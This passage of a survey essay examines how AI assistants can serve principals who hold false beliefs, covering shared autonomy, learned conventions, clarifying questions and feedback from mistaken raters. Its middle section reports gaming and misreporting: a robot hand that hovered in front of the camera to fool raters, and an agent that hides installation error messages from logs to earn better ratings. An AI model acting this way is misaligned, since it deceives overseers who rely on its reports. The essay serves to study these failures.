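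One of the simulated pilots comes close to having a false belief, because it steered towards the landing site as if there were no gravity and never fired the main engine. When flying with this pilot, a copilot trained with it landed 46 of 100 flights, while a copilot trained with the slow pilot landed none. The first copilot had learned to turn this pilot's systematic errors into useful actions without being told what they were. Methods that infer a goal by assuming sensible behaviour can fail on errors like these.

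An office assistant could learn to help Ana in a similar way if it were rewarded whenever the client received the right document. After enough swaps, it could learn to send the other file when the log showed she had been away. But it would have learned a cue rule, so it might send the wrong file the first time a colleague told her about a swap. It would also need someone to report which document was right, whereas a failed landing is obvious.

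Du and colleagues added empowerment to this kind of training by giving a copilot a bonus for keeping the lander controllable. They used the variance of simulated end positions as a proxy for empowerment because it takes less computation. Their 20 participants landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that had no bonus. When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

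*Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) gives the agent even less information about the goal. The agent makes the smallest correction to the user's action that satisfies some general constraints. It improved performance in lander and drone tasks with no other knowledge of the goal. Such an agent would send the draft unless one of the constraints happened to prevent it.

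### Learning to show and ask

Another approach is for the assistant and a principal to learn to communicate with each other. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two agents together on a five-by-five grid containing two kinds of object. The agents shared a reward of +1 for collecting the right kind and −1 for the wrong kind. Only the principal knew which kind was right, and neither agent could send messages, so the assistant had to learn which it was from the principal's movements.

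When there was no penalty for moving, the pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal alone and 4.9 when the assistant also knew the target. When the principal had a penalty of 0.4 for moving, the pair scored 3.6, of which the assistant earned 3.2, and a principal alone scored 1.2. The assistant had learned that a principal's staying still was also informative, because she would have moved if the nearest object had been worth collecting.

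In a related experiment, *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) compared a principal acting alone with one assisted by a trained helper. Alone, the principal took 29.48 actions per episode and earned 5.99 out of a possible 10. With the helper, it took 3.98 actions and the pair earned 9.29. The principal made a few moves at the start to show what it wanted, then left the rest to the helper.

In one of Woodward and colleagues' experiments, the assistant and principal also developed a way of asking and answering questions that nobody had programmed. Each agent could see only the neighbouring cells, and the assistant knew the target in half of the tasks. When it did not know, it asked by moving into the principal's field of view. The principal answered by approaching until it could see the object, then taking one more step only if the assistant should collect it.

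Ten people later took the principal's place in a version with lemons and plums. They scored 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games, the assistant chose the wrong fruit throughout. In the remaining games, people and the assistant scored 4.7 together, about the same as the pairs that had trained together, so the assistant's difficulty was in understanding what people were signalling.

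The principal in training always knew the right target, so the assistant had no reason to doubt what the principal's movements meant. Suppose a person wants plums and walks towards a cell where she remembers seeing one, but someone has replaced it with a lemon. An assistant that can see the lemon has good reason to conclude that she wants lemons. The designers could add such swaps to the training while still rewarding the pair for the right fruit. The assistant might then learn to wait until the principal was close enough to see the object, without being given a variable for her beliefs.

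### Conventions between partners

The signals that these pairs develop are conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) summarises the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem that has other possible solutions. Woodward and colleagues noticed that both agents in a pair tended to make their first move in the same direction, but the direction varied between training runs. An assistant would therefore work less well with a principal from another pair.

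*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) measured how well agents that learned only from each other perform with people. In the paper's illustrative competitive game, an AI expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In its cooperative game, the AI expects 8 points with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake. Training an agent with copies of itself is therefore much safer preparation for competition than for cooperation.

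"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" introduced the Overcooked environment that Myers and colleagues later used. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. In one kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup there while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another, the agents acted as if everyone would walk round the kitchen in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

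The researchers also recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one program to imitate the players, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to cook with it. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher in three kitchens than agents trained only with other agents, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the person was mainly testing what the AI would do. With those games included, the advantage over agents trained with copies of themselves narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

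The successful agent had no explicit model of its partner during play. The imitation program was part of its training environment, and the agent learned a policy that worked well there. Its results depended on the quality of the imitation, and it did less well in the two kitchens where the imitation was poor.

Training with more varied partners can also help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with many different conventions scored significantly higher with people in one kitchen than an expert human partner did. But the training partners' goals have to include what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose varied partners had all made onion soup. When a human tried to make tomato soup, it added onions and spoiled the order.

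Researchers often study conventions with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play five colours of card in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and players give each other hints about colour or number. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that agents that train together may come to use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card". A new partner has no way of knowing this. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) defines the aim of zero-shot coordination as finding training methods whose agents can cooperate even when trained separately.

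One such method, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices between equivalent options, such as which colour carries a special meaning. It does not remove every private code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that Hanabi agents could still use a hint of any colour to request a particular move. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with the partners they trained with, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with a program that imitated human players.

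Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets its partners' past moves. At the first level, the agent updates its beliefs about the cards as though those moves had been random. As *The Convention Gap* (2026) explains, the agent then learns almost nothing from a hint beyond its literal content, so "blue" means only that certain cards are blue. Each later level adds interpretation based on the level before, which leaves less room for arbitrary codes. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners was much smaller than for Other-Play, and agents at every level did better with the imitation program.

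The beliefs in the method's name are the agent's own beliefs about the cards. Literal interpretation is safe in Hanabi because the rules require every hint to be true and the player giving it can see the cards. Office instructions carry no such guarantee, and an agent that took Ana's words literally would send the draft.

Ana and her agent could avoid the problem by always referring to documents with links that still work after someone moves the file. She could then paste the link to the contract, and the agent would open the right file despite the swap, without needing to know where she thought it was.

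### Clarifying questions

An agent that is unsure can ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* by removing details from descriptions of software problems and letting coding agents question a simulated user who had the full description. Agents solved more problems when they asked, but often had trouble telling an incomplete description from a complete one.

The simulated user knew the missing details, so a relevant question would get a useful answer, whereas Ana lacks the important fact and doesn't know she lacks it. Her instruction also has no gap, because folder A contains exactly one file. An agent that asks only when an instruction is incomplete would have no reason to ask.

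An agent that asks may still phrase the question badly. Suppose it says, "You want me to send the file in folder A, is that right?" Ana says yes because she still holds the false belief that led to her instruction. The agent can then rule out a slip of the tongue, but it learns nothing about the swap.

For the goal-only agent of the previous section, this answer does real harm. Her instruction had cut its confidence in the contract from 90% to 32%, so it asked. If it assumes that she would also confirm the wrong folder by accident only 5% of the time, its confidence becomes

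$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05^2}{0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.95^2} \approx 0.02$$

The agent is now about 98% sure that Ana wants the draft, so it sends the draft. The value of 8 points calculated earlier for a question depended on Ana giving the right answer, but she does not answer this question correctly.

A better question is "Folder A contains the draft. Do you want me to send it?" This tells Ana the fact she was missing. The question in Woodward and colleagues' grid worked similarly, because the principal went to look at the object before answering.

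Suppose Ana asks an agent to email a contract to a client. The agent can check that it has the right file without a belief model if it always describes a file's contents and asks her to confirm before sending it. But her instruction depends on many other facts, and she may also be wrong about the client's address, whether the contract has been signed or who else will receive the email. If the agent lists everything, she will soon stop reading. It could use a fixed rule to decide which facts to mention, but a belief model would let it pick the ones she is likely to have wrong.

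Answering an assistant's questions also takes time and attention. Ellis and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer assistants that don't depend on asking questions, at least while someone is concentrating on writing code.

### The norms of a role

A new legal assistant knows little about what her employer believes, but she can avoid many mistakes by doing what a careful person in her job does. She opens an attachment before sending it, checks with someone before a draft goes to a client, and keeps a copy of anything she deletes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly suggests that Claude consider what an exemplary professional would do in its position.

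An agent that follows such norms tries to meet the standard for its role. It assumes the standard suits the principal, but does not have to infer what this particular principal thinks or exactly what she wants. Many of these norms exist because people made predictable mistakes. Opening attachments is a useful habit because employers often misremember what is in a file, so the norm contains some information about what principals tend to believe.

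In Ana's case, the agent would open the file, see that it was a draft and tell her before sending it. With the payoffs used earlier, this earns 8 points whether or not she knows about the swap. The belief-modelling agent averaged 1.8 points more when it began 90% sure that she wanted the contract sent, but only 0.1 more when it had no idea which file she wanted.

The norm helps only if the mistake is visible. If both documents were final contracts for the same client and Ana had confused their locations, neither would look wrong to someone who opened it. Norms can also make an agent too cautious for an unusual principal. A lawyer who sends clients drafts every day would have to answer the same question every day, unless the agent learned to make an exception for her.

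### Where the modelling takes place

None of these methods uses an explicit belief model, but they differ in what else they leave out and in where their information about people comes from.

| Method | Does it need the principal's particular goal? | Source of information about people |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | No | How human actions affect later states |
| Correction to fit constraints | No | The designers' choice of constraints |
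| Role norms | Only in outline | Other people's experience in the role |
| Clarifying questions | Yes | The principal's answers |
| Joint training | Yes | A simulated principal |
| Model-free shared autonomy | Yes, through the user's input | Rewards for successful tasks |
| Training with a model of human play | Only if people's goals differ | Recordings of people |

Empowerment and general constraints don't require a model of the principal's goals or beliefs. They are most useful when the principal remains in control and can see what is happening, which is uncommon in delegation. Clarifying questions leave much of the work to the principal.

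The last three methods in the table move the modelling, which can include modelling beliefs, into training. An engineer could write a simulator in which a simulated Ana's beliefs are an explicit variable, updated whenever she opens a folder or reads a message. The engineer could then train an assistant in the simulator, reward it for sending the right file, and deploy only the resulting policy. This would be a practical way to approximate the previous section's table of histories and actions. The assistant would be only as good as the simulator's account of how people come to be mistaken, and the design alone would not show whether the trained network had developed its own belief model.

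## Learning a goal from feedback based on mistaken beliefs

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes using human feedback to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The training method was much like the one later used for InstructGPT, except that people chose between pairs of short video clips instead of ranking written answers. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The raters believed they had seen a grasp, so their feedback reinforced this behavior.

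An office assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone has swapped the contract in folder A for the draft, and the rater doesn't know. When the rater watches the assistant send the file in folder A, they think the client received the contract, so they give the assistant full marks for sending the draft.

OpenAI solved the problem with the hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. This removed the false belief, so nobody had to model it. But someone first had to notice that the raters were mistaken, and raters can't always see or understand everything an AI system does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite later experiments in which language models misled people who had too little time or expertise to check answers and code. They propose correcting for the rater's mistake, rather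 than preventing it, by modelling what the rater thinks happened.

### Features, beliefs and scores

Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A person's values, *R*, give each feature a number that shows how much she likes it. The true value of a piece of behaviour, *ξ*, is

$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle = \sum_{\omega} [\lambda(\xi)](\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

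where *λ(ξ)* lists how strongly each feature, *ω*, is really present. The angle brackets mean that we multiply each feature's strength by its value and add up the results.

The rater does not have access to *λ(ξ)*. She sees an observation, *o*, such as a video, and forms a belief, *ε(o)*, about how strongly each feature is present. Her feedback is therefore

$$G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

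Both equations contain the same values, so a learner that knows *ε* can work out what she values from her feedback, even if she is mistaken about what happened.

Suppose a rater values a grasp at 1 and hovering in front of the ball at 0. She watches a video of hovering and is 80% sure that it shows a grasp. Her score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Three learners, all told that the hand was really hovering, could interpret this score differently:

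| Learner | What it takes the rater to believe | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| No belief model | The hand is hovering | Hovering is worth 0.8 |
| Correct belief model | 80% sure of a grasp | Grasping is worth 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |
| Wrong belief model | 40% sure of a grasp | Grasping is worth 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 |

The first learner will train the hand to hover, at least if a real grasp looks no more convincing and is harder to do. The third learner still prefers grasping to hovering, so its error does no harm if those are the only options, but it would do harm if grasping could damage the ball. A learner that values a grasp at 2 would grasp even if this caused damage that the rater counts as a loss of 1.5, although the rater would prefer no grasp.

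Real raters usually compare two clips instead of giving scores. Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, but that is normally enough to identify the best behaviour.

### Taking feedback at face value

An earlier paper examined what happens when the learner has no belief model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show that standard training on human feedback then favours the policy, *π*, that maximises

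$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\big[G_{\mathcal{O}}(O(\xi))\big]$$

where *O(ξ)* is the part of the behaviour that the rater sees. This is the average value that the rater thinks she is getting, which may differ from the value she gets.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" describes two ways that learning from such feedback can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the policy's results more than they would the best policy's, so it looks better to them. In overjustification, raters underestimate the policy's results less than they would the best policy's, but it achieves less of what they want. A doctoral student overjustifies if she spends her whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

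Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. The proof assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. In one, the agent can add a command that hides error messages. The log always shows a successful installation, but it shows an error message after a failed one only if the agent did not use the command. When the log shows neither, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software. Unless she is suspicious enough of such logs, hiding errors earns the best ratings.

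In the other example, the log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. A rater who doubts that a blank log means success will reward the agent for printing long progress reports, even though she would rather not read them. If she trusts a blank log too much, the agent does best by skipping the installation.

If the raters knew exactly which policy had produced the behaviour and reasoned perfectly about it, they would know how often a silent log hides a failure, and their mistakes would do no harm. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

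### Ambiguity and completeness

The learner with the correct belief model could recover the value of grasping only because it already knew that hovering was worth 0. Without that knowledge, it has one equation with two unknowns, *g* for the value of grasping and *h* for hovering:

$$0.8g + 0.2h = 0.8$$

A rater with *g* = 1 and *h* = 0 would give this score, but so would one with *g* = 0 and *h* = 4, who loves hovering and thinks there is a 20% chance that she is seeing it. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" for the differences in value that the feedback cannot settle even when the learner knows the rater's beliefs exactly. More ratings of the same video would not reduce it.

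A video filmed from the side can resolve the ambiguity. The rater is then certain that the hand is hovering and gives a score of 0. The learner can then infer that *h* = 0, so *g* must be 1. The belief model is now complete, meaning that no ambiguity remains. A belief model is sure to be complete if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes she has seen.

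Lang and Forré illustrate completeness with a child, Alice, who judges stories by four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She hears four stories that mix these features differently and scores them −3, 1, 0 and 4. The scores give four equations with four unknowns, and the only solution is that she values non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1, moral lessons at −1 and rule-breaking at −2. Three of the stories would be enough if the designer already knew that a child's value for scariness is always the negative of her value for moral lessons.

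Another example shows that ambiguity in feedback can be dangerous. A rater scores four blocks of code and does not notice that one contains a security vulnerability. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, a learner could conclude that she likes vulnerabilities without contradicting any of her scores. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first one. The designer therefore has to know which vulnerabilities she noticed, but she does not have to notice them all.

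Lang and colleagues tested this kind of correction in their software examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew. In four test cases, a learner without a belief model never found the best policy, while one with a belief model found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. In the failed case, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback was ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the values of installing with and without that command. They also describe a case in which some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to a worse policy than ignoring the rater's beliefs would.

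### Covering

No designer has a full list of the features a rater cares about, so Lang and Forré ask whether a designer can learn her goal from her feedback using a model that differs from the true model of her beliefs. One belief model covers a second if, whatever values a person described by the second might have, the first can reproduce both the true value of every behaviour and the score she would give to every observation. If the covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit her feedback will give the right value for every behaviour.

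In their example, a hand has to press a button in a grid of four squares. The rater cares only about where the hand is relative to the button, so an arrangement and its mirror image are the same to her. The designer's model lists all sixteen arrangements separately, but it covers the rater's model because the designer can give mirror images the same value.

But a larger model can also leave more ambiguity. The rater watches the grid from below and cannot tell how high up the hand and button are, so two arrangements that mirror each other top to bottom look identical to her. If the designer's model allows any values at all, adding 1 to the value of pressing in one of these arrangements and subtracting 1 in the other would leave every score she gives unchanged, because the two changes cancel out. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears once the designer requires mirror images to have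 equal values and assumes that only pressing can earn a reward.

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Its internal features would represent both what happened and what the rater thinks happened. This would work if each of the rater's features were a weighted sum of the foundation model's, with the same weights for real and believed features. Sparse autoencoders, which translate the internal activity of language models into features that people can interpret, give some reason to think such weights exist. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they offer this proposal as a starting point for experiments.

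### Errors in the model of the human

Even a good model of a rater will contain errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much harm such errors do. It looks at demonstrations instead of ratings, so the learner watches someone perform a task and infers her goal from her actions. Some of the errors it studies are false beliefs about how the world works, such as thinking that a vehicle needs less power to move than it does.

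They first show that, for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any model of the demonstrator, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose goal the learner gets badly wrong. This person is odd, however, because she differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data and behaves almost as predicted at even slightly different ones.

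Their second result excludes such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to values. More precisely, the logarithm of the probability of each action must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, *θ*. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*))\big]$$

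The left side is the average squared error in the inferred goal. On the right side, *D_KL* measures how far the person's real behaviour, *π\**, differs from the model's prediction, *π̃*, in each state, *s*. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. A small error in the model therefore causes only a small error in the inferred goal.

Experiments supported the second result. Hong and colleagues collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model step by step from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated these people, its estimate of the landing site improved. No small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

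This reassurance depends on the assumption that a learner with the correct model could identify the goal from the data, which Hong and colleagues call rather strong. In terms of the rating problem, they assume there is no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues have a similar theorem for ratings, which shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. It also requires that no ambiguity remains.

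A learner that ignores a person's mistakes is still making an assumption about her. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew what kind of irrationality a person had with learners that treated everyone as approximately rational. Wrongly assuming rationality impaired the learners far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she saw both concludes that the larger reward is worth little more to her than the nearby one.

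### Obedience as the alternative

A designer who doubts her model of people can have the robot do as it is told. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a blindly obedient robot with one that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it thinks she would like best. They measure the difference by the autonomy advantage,

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s, \pi_R(h)) - R(s, o)\big]$$

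where *o* here is the person's order, *π_R(h)* is what the robot does given its history of orders, and *R* is the reward to the person. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of her is right, the best inferring robot gains an advantage. It can only do this by sometimes disobeying.

The advantage can become negative if the model is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot too few or too many features for describing the person's preferences. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed too often but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. It disobeyed too often when features were missing, and could then do worse than the obedient robot. For example, an agent might be able to represent how recent a document is but not whether it is confidential. If Ana asks for an older version because the new one contains private information, the agent can explain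 her request only as a mistake, and may send the new one.

Wrong assumptions about how often people make mistakes did less damage. One of the robots acts on whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable, and it acts the same way whatever error rate it assumes. The actions of the robot that would be best if its model were perfect can change with the assumed error rate.

Milli and colleagues also gave the first of these robots a way to check its model. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so a robot whose model has enough features should nearly always agree with an order considered alone. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out whether it would have disobeyed each one. If it often would have, its model probably lacks an important feature, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and just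 as well when they weren't.

The mistakes in these simulations are random, so they average out as the robot receives more orders. But a false belief can produce the same mistake every time. If Ana asks for the wrong folder every day for a week, a robot that treats her errors as random will become more and more confident that she wants the draft. The robot could also pass the check, since wanting the draft explains every order.

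### When a poor belief model is worse than none

Suppose the rater who values grasping at 1 and hovering at 0 sees two videos. The first shows a real grasp, and she is 80% sure it is one. The second shows hovering, but she is 60% sure it is a grasp. She rates them 0.8 and 0.6.

| Learner | Assumed belief in a grasp, first video | Second video | Inferred value of grasping | Of hovering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
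| No belief model | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Correct belief model | 80% | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Poor belief model | 65% | 70% | −0.6 | 3.4 |

The learner with no belief model underestimates the difference between grasping and hovering, but it trains the hand to grasp. The poor belief model is wrong by only 15 and 10 percentage points, yet it trains the hand to hover. If *S₁* and *S₂* are the scores and *p₁* and *p₂* are the assumed beliefs, subtracting one equation from the other gives

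$$g - h = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{p_1 - p_2}$$

In the poor model, the wrong video is the more convincing one, so the denominator has the wrong sign and the preference is reversed. The denominator is also small, which makes the error large. If the videos were clearer, so that the rater was 95% sure of a grasp in one and 5% sure in the other, errors of the same size in the model would give values of about 1.23 for grasping and −0.16 for hovering.

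Now suppose that hovering looks more like a grasp than a real grasp does, as it might if the hand is in front of the camera. The rater is 60% sure that the video of the real grasp shows a grasp, and 80% sure that the video of hovering does. A learner without a belief model prefers hovering. A learner with a belief model prefers grasping as long as the model is right about which video is more convincing, even if its percentages are far off.

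A poor belief model is therefore worse than none when people's feedback already ranks the real outcomes correctly and the model is wrong about which observations convinced them. This is most likely when their beliefs differ little from one observation to the next. When what people see leads them to reverse the ranking, a rough model can be much better than none. A designer can tell which case applies by showing a few raters the full scene and comparing their scores with those of raters who saw only the video. Lang and colleagues suggest a related approach, mixing a few expensive, fully informed ratings with cheaper ones.

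In all these rating methods, the designer of the training process can model the raters' beliefs, as the designer could with the simulated Ana in the simulator, and the robot need not represent those beliefs itself. The raters are also usually different people from the principal. Correcting for the raters' beliefs about the files during training could teach an assistant that clients should receive contracts and not old drafts, but the assistant would not learn from this whether Ana has heard about today's swap.

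## Whether training produces belief models on its own

A designer who trains an assistant with simulated people, or who corrects feedback for the raters' mistakes, has written a model of somebody's beliefs, but the trained assistant may not contain one. Most training methods don't explicitly require an assistant to track what its principal believes, though it might learn to if that improved its results. Several theorems show that agents that succeed at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model of their environment, and an assistant's environment includes its principal's beliefs.

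### What capable agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision in an environment whose variables affect each other. A shift changes how some of these variables behave, for instance by fixing a value or adding noise. The agent finds out what has changed and must do well without further training. A doctor is in this position when she moves to a ward where every patient has already received a new treatment.

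If the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, someone who sees only its choices can reconstruct a causal model of which variables in the environment affect which others, and how. The model includes every variable that directly or indirectly affects the payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model's errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine the payoff, and that some shifts change which decision is best. It also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments.

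*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see and reach all of them, and that the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. The proof also assumes that, for every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

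The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely Ana is to read a text message straight away. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- press a blue button, then text her ten times and have her read at most six of the messages straight away
- press a red button, then text her ten times and have her read more than six straight away.

If the true probability is 0.7, she has a 35% chance of reading at most six, so a good agent presses the red button. If we change the threshold from six to seven, the chance of staying within it rises to 62% and the agent presses the blue button. The switch tells us that the probability is close to 0.7. We can do the same for the outcome of any action in any state, and our estimate, *P̂*, of the true probability, *P*, will satisfy

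$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the average error fell as depth increased, at about the rate in the formula, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The theorem may not guarantee that an agent has learned about rare events. Suppose colleagues swap Ana's files one day in 50, so *P* is 0.02. For an agent that handles goals of depth 51 with *δ* at 0.1, the formula allows an error of almost 3 percentage points, so the agent might act as if swaps never happened. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to achieve immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities.

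Both theorems concern information that someone could extract from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show that the agent uses a world model, for example to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in a table, like the one described earlier, would also satisfy the theorem, because we could offer it the same bets.

### Adding Ana's beliefs to the environment

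None of these proofs mentions a principal's beliefs, so applying them to Ana is an inference. Her belief seems to fit naturally into the environment as one more variable, which depends on what she has seen and affects what she says. But Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect the payoff. When the agent sends a file, the payoff depends on which file it sends and which one Ana wants, not on what she believes, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has learned anything about her belief.

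The theorem would apply if the agent instead had to leave a printed contract wherever Ana will look for it, which is a practical version of the Sally-Anne test. The payoff would then depend on where she looks, which depends on where she thinks the contract is. An agent that did this job almost perfectly under every shift, including shifts that changed her belief and nothing else, would have to encode how her belief depends on what she sees and how it affects where she looks.

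The theorem about many goals needs a different adjustment, because the agent cannot see Ana's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that theorem to agents that see only part of the environment and may act at random, provided *δ* is below a half. If Ana's beliefs are part of the hidden state, an agent that can achieve goals such as "text Ana ten times and have her believe the message more than six times" must encode how often a text changes her mind.

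The goals in this theorem refer directly to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe doesn't need to know the hidden world. Most of an office assistant's goals concern files and clients, not what Ana thinks. Even an agent that knew how often texts change people's minds might not keep track of what Ana thinks today.

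*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) provides a better basis for the inference, because its theorem concerns what an agent must remember about the current case. A condition is fixed at the start of each episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent observes events, stores something about them in memory, and then acts on its memory and its goal. Yamin and colleagues prove that if two conditions lead to the same situation but call for different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must have different memories in the two cases.

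In the folder case, the hidden condition could be whether the colleague has texted Ana about the swap. The agent reads the log, and some time later Ana asks for "the file in folder A". If she received a text, the agent should send the draft. If she did not, it should send the contract. With the payoffs used earlier, sending the right file beats asking by 2 points and beats sending the wrong file by 20. If we ignore discounting and assume that Ana always makes this request, the theorem becomes

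$$\text{TV} \ge 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{g}$$

Here *ε* is how many points the agent falls short of the best score under each condition, and *g* is the gap between the right action and the next best. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if each of the agent's memories is equally likely under both conditions and 1 if no memory can occur under both.

An agent that falls half a point short must have a distance of at least 0.5. An agent that always asks falls 2 points short, so we can't use the formula to infer anything about its memory. If the agent can't ask, the gap grows to 20 points, and falling half a point short then requires a distance of at least 0.95.

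This shows that a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ depending on whether Ana knows. But the agent could simply remember the log. Its memory would then differ because the log contains a text message in one case and not in the other, even if nothing in the agent represented what Ana concluded from the message.

In Yamin and colleagues' experiment, for example, an agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, which the agent can find out only by trying one. The researchers trained several agents, then used a probe on each agent's internal activity when it returned to the fork to read whether the controls were swapped.

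| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on return to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% |
| No memory, but told the condition | 100% | not applicable |

The agent without memory did worse than one that picked a direction at random and stuck to it, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The most successful agent that had to discover the condition just received its last few steps as input. A probe could decode the hidden condition from the agents with memory, but the researchers did not test whether the agents used the state it found.

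### What the training has to include

These theorems all assume an agent that already performs well, so they do not show that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt warn that even when an agent has an incentive to learn a causal model, a simple reward signal may not be enough for it to do so. If several causal models fit the training data equally well, the agent can't learn from those data which one is true.

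If every simulated Ana in the training data is right about her folders, a separate record of what she thinks never improves the agent's score. If she is wrong only when she was away during a swap, the cue rule about absence is enough for a perfect score. Training encourages a belief model only if her beliefs sometimes differ from the facts and no single visible cue accounts for all the differences.

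The feedback must also reward the right response in those cases, which is difficult if the rater shares Ana's mistake. If asking carries only a small penalty, training may produce an agent that always asks, because it would then gain little from tracking what Ana knows.

### Agents trained to predict others

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to watch simulated agents and predict what they would do. One part of ToMnet summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises what it has done so far in the current one, and a third combines these summaries into a prediction. The designers did not specify what either summary should contain.

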